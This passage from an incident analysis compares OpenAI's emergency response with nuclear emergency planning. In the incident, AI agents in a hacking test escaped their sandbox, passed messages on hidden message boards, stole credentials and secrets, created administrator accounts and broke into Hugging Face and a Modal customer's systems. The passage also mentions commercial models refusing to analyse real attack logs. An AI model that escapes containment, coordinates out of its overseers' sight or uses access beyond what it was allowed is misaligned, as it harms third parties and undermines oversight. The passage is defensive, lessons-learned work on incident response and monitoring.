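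| 20 July | OpenAI contains the activity, connects it to Hugging Face and tells the company |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work with the main model's family |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down another checkpoint, a saved version of a model, from the same family |

All three of OpenAI's alerts came on a weekend. The last arrived at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where the company is based.

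The technical report includes a table of events in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), from which the main delays follow:

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Team sees unpermitted internet access, about 26 May | Staff open a security incident, 5 July | About 40 days |
| Alert of 27 June | Staff take the service offline, 5 July | 8 days |
| Tests resume, 7 July | Agents reach the internet, 8 July, 00:06 | A day or less |
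| Agents reach the internet | First data from Hugging Face, 11 July, 04:38 | 3 days 4.5 hours |
| First data from Hugging Face | OpenAI's alert, 19 July, 12:03 | 8 days 7 hours |
| Alert of 19 July | Staff begin stopping the tests, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |

### The trigger

The team that noticed the odd behaviour in May had seen a barrier fail, since agents were reaching the internet from an environment that should have prevented it. Under a plan like Larkfield's, that failure alone would have been an alert, no matter who noticed it.

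On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alert to agents using the message board. Eight days later, the leaders responsible for the 5 July incident still didn't know that the board existed or why it mattered.

A trigger in May might have changed the outcome more than anything else, because the model that later drove the attack was still in training. OpenAI's later review found that this kind of probing increased over one of the training runs behind the model, and that training sometimes rewarded it. The agents that set up a new message board in July had trained while the old one was open. OpenAI says only that the rewards may have contributed, but the possibility matters for emergency planning because a model in training, unlike a reactor, might learn from an incident that its operators ignore.

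It's easy to be unfair to the team in May, because readers of the report know which signals mattered, while the team may have seen many strange things that came to nothing. OpenAI hasn't published how many. But a trigger would only have required the team to report what they saw to someone with the authority to act, not to predict an attack on another company.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote "should have" instead, which is fairer.

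### The authority to stop the run

By 27 June, on-call staff knew that agents in a hacking test were using an internal service to pass messages and get into the network. They advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the run. The company hasn't explained why. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains no reasoning from any employee, and the omission matters most for this decision.

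The most charitable explanation is that staff expected to see hacking during a hacking test. But under the nuclear exemption for planned work, they would have had to check whether the test allowed agents to use the service in this way. The test didn't allow this, so they would have had to declare an emergency.

OpenAI also hasn't said who made the final decision, or whether the on-call staff could have stopped the run themselves, as a nuclear plant's shift manager can stop a reactor.

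A stop on 27 June would have ended a serious break-in about eight days sooner. The agents had gained administrator access to the internal service the evening before, and staff didn't discover this until 5 July. A stop would probably also have prevented the outage. But it might not have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI cut the agents off on 5 July and they got out again soon after the tests resumed.

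### Notification

OpenAI couldn't have warned Hugging Face during the attack because it didn't know that its agents were responsible, so even a perfect contact list wouldn't have helped before 13 July.

OpenAI had a better opportunity to check its own agents on 16 July, when Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by autonomous agents that seemed to run on software made for security research. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data. A sensible plan would also have a developer check its own agents whenever another company reports such an attack. OpenAI could have done this two days before the agents' most serious break-in at OpenAI itself.

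This would have been a precaution rather than an obvious step. Hugging Face named no suspect and thought the attacker might be using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one. Still, OpenAI was running hacking tests with many agents and had dealt with a break-in by some of them less than two weeks earlier.

OpenAI discovered the connection almost by accident on 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them during its own response, as Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. Each company had evidence that the other needed, which is a strong argument for contacting a possible victim before understanding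 what happened.

From that point OpenAI notified people quickly. It told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day, far sooner than the 15 days that California allows for most reports. It had already told the maker of the faulty software about the first flaw on 6 July, one day after opening the security incident.

Some other victims waited longer to be notified. The agents used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and OpenAI (2026) said on 28 July that it was still notifying service owners. It gave no dates for these notices. One program the agents took over belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. They first ran their own commands there on 9 July, ten days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate.

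### Stopping the agents

The afternoon of 19 July is the clearest case in which a faster response would have limited the damage:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents have stolen credentials and used them to read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys |
| 15:59 | Agents take full control of the server beneath their environment |
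| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:34 | An agent solves its assigned task |
| 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the tests |

A nuclear operator would have had to declare an emergency by 12:18. OpenAI could probably have prevented everything else in the table by pausing the agents at any time in the first two and a half hours.

But the alert reported only unusual activity by certain internal accounts, and staff had to work out which agents were behind it. OpenAI is now developing a tool to find and halt tests across the company by type of task or agent, which suggests that responders didn't have a quick way to do this in July. An instruction to stop all hacking tests before investigating would have helped only if responders could carry it out.

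Once they understood the problem, OpenAI's staff acted thoroughly. In the first hours of 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 folders used for messages. Later that day they blocked the hacking test from running and initially cut off outside network access for all work in that research environment.

Shutting down the model took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the model's family had been shut down and the weights locked up. But OpenAI says it stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and doesn't explain the difference. It found the last checkpoint on 29 July, ten days after the alert. This checkpoint had little traffic, so the delay may not have mattered, but a similar delay could matter in a worse incident. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping a current list of every copy and where it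 runs.

### The restart on 7 July

OpenAI's response on 5 July was much better than the one on 27 June. Staff took the service offline, preserved its data, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service with tighter restrictions. The new restrictions blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July. The agents then found a different, previously unknown flaw in the same service and were back on the internet within about a day of the restart.

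The most relevant of the four restart conditions suggested earlier for AI developers is that new attempts to escape, by the same route and by similar ones, must fail. OpenAI hasn't reported running such a test before the restart. A test might have found the second flaw, but only if the testers were as skilled and persistent as the agents, so it's far from certain that this condition would have protected Hugging Face.

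It would have been more reliable to assume that the service had other flaws and keep it disconnected from the internet. OpenAI did something similar after 19 July, when it removed the service from the research environment entirely. On 5 July, leaders thought they were dealing with a break-in on one internal server, so this would have looked excessive to them. It would have looked much more reasonable if they had known that agents had been reaching the internet since May. The missed report in May therefore probably did the most damage at the restart.

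OpenAI has been more cautious since. It decides separately whether each kind of research may resume, and its largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of August.

### How Hugging Face caught the attack

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its systems without OpenAI's help. Its monitoring used AI models to sort real warnings from routine noise, and several signals together exposed the break-in. The last recorded action came at 14:14 on 13 July, after staff had cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. That was about 58 hours after the agents first extracted data and almost six days before OpenAI's alert.

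The company then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials and published a disclosure within three days. It reported the attack to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*).

The response still had a serious weakness. Hugging Face's system connected the signals but didn't alert on-call staff, according to TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*. SANS adds that the agents' early probes each fell below the threshold for escalation. Much of the break-in also took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that severe ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

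A developer adapting the nuclear scheme for AI will probably need an exception to the rule that two alerts are still an alert, because a capable agent may set off many minor alarms and never a major one. The AI matrix could instead raise the emergency class as weak signals accumulate, as the nuclear scheme does when a plant loses more barriers.

Hugging Face also ran into the refusals that SANS warns defenders about. Its staff needed AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial models, which rejected the real attack commands in the logs. They then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines, and finished in hours what would usually take days. A drill could have revealed the problem beforehand, but a tabletop exercise with no real logs would probably have missed it.

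### OpenAI's revised plan

OpenAI's August documents describe four changes that correspond to parts of a plant's emergency plan:

| Change | Content | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity-based triggers | Behaviour that staff must escalate, such as attempts to get around a boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents, with a response for each level | In development |
| Decision rights | Who may pause work, isolate systems, coordinate warnings to affected parties and approve a restart | Planned, with no roles published |
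| 30-minute rule | After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false | In use |
| Automatic stop | Software ends a test if the staff it pages don't respond | In development |

The 30-minute rule is the most important change already in use because a severe alert now stops the run unless staff can show that nothing is wrong. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop.

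A pause under the rule could take an hour, longer than its name suggests, because OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting the activity and staff then have another 30 to decide. On 19 July, that would have meant a pause by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the reported time of the secrets' theft. On 11 July, however, the agents were sharing working credentials with one another 26 minutes after first extracting data from Hugging Face. An alert at the first extraction would have come too late for people to prevent the sharing.

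OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitoring software reads the reasoning a model writes as it works. Before the incident, OpenAI had used it on many training runs, but not on these tests. With a day's warning, a decision within 30 minutes would have been fast enough to protect Hugging Face.

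The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after the fact, having improved its monitors during its review to better recognise this particular behaviour. The agents also wrote openly about what they were doing, which future models may not do. A page sent one day before the breach could still have come after the agents took over the program at Modal on 9 July. "More than a day" might mean two or three days, but OpenAI hasn't said.

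An alert also has to lead to the right decision. Staff received an alert on 27 June and correctly identified the test that had caused it. If the same thing happened now, they might call the alert a false positive because they could explain it, or the system might not rank it as severe. OpenAI should therefore count an alert as a false positive only if the activity stayed within the test's permitted limits. Staff shouldn't let a test keep running just because they know it caused the alert.

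### Whether anyone has tested the changes

OpenAI has published some evidence about detection. It tested another safeguard, an AI reviewer that checks risky actions before an agent carries them out, on a set of records from the incident. OpenAI found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. It also plans to have its own models attack its test environments regularly and to use automated probes to check that its monitoring works.

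By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). This monitoring covers tests like those in July, which were not monitored.

These measures test software, but most of the failures in May and June were by people who did not pass on information or stop a run. Neither of the August documents reports a drill in which paged staff had to decide within 30 minutes, or a test of how long it takes to stop every agent. OpenAI told a reporter in October that it holds preparedness exercises, but gave no results.

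The alert of 27 June would make a good first scenario. Controllers could send a similar alert early on a Sunday morning to a team that doesn't know about the exercise, and see whether anyone pauses the run.
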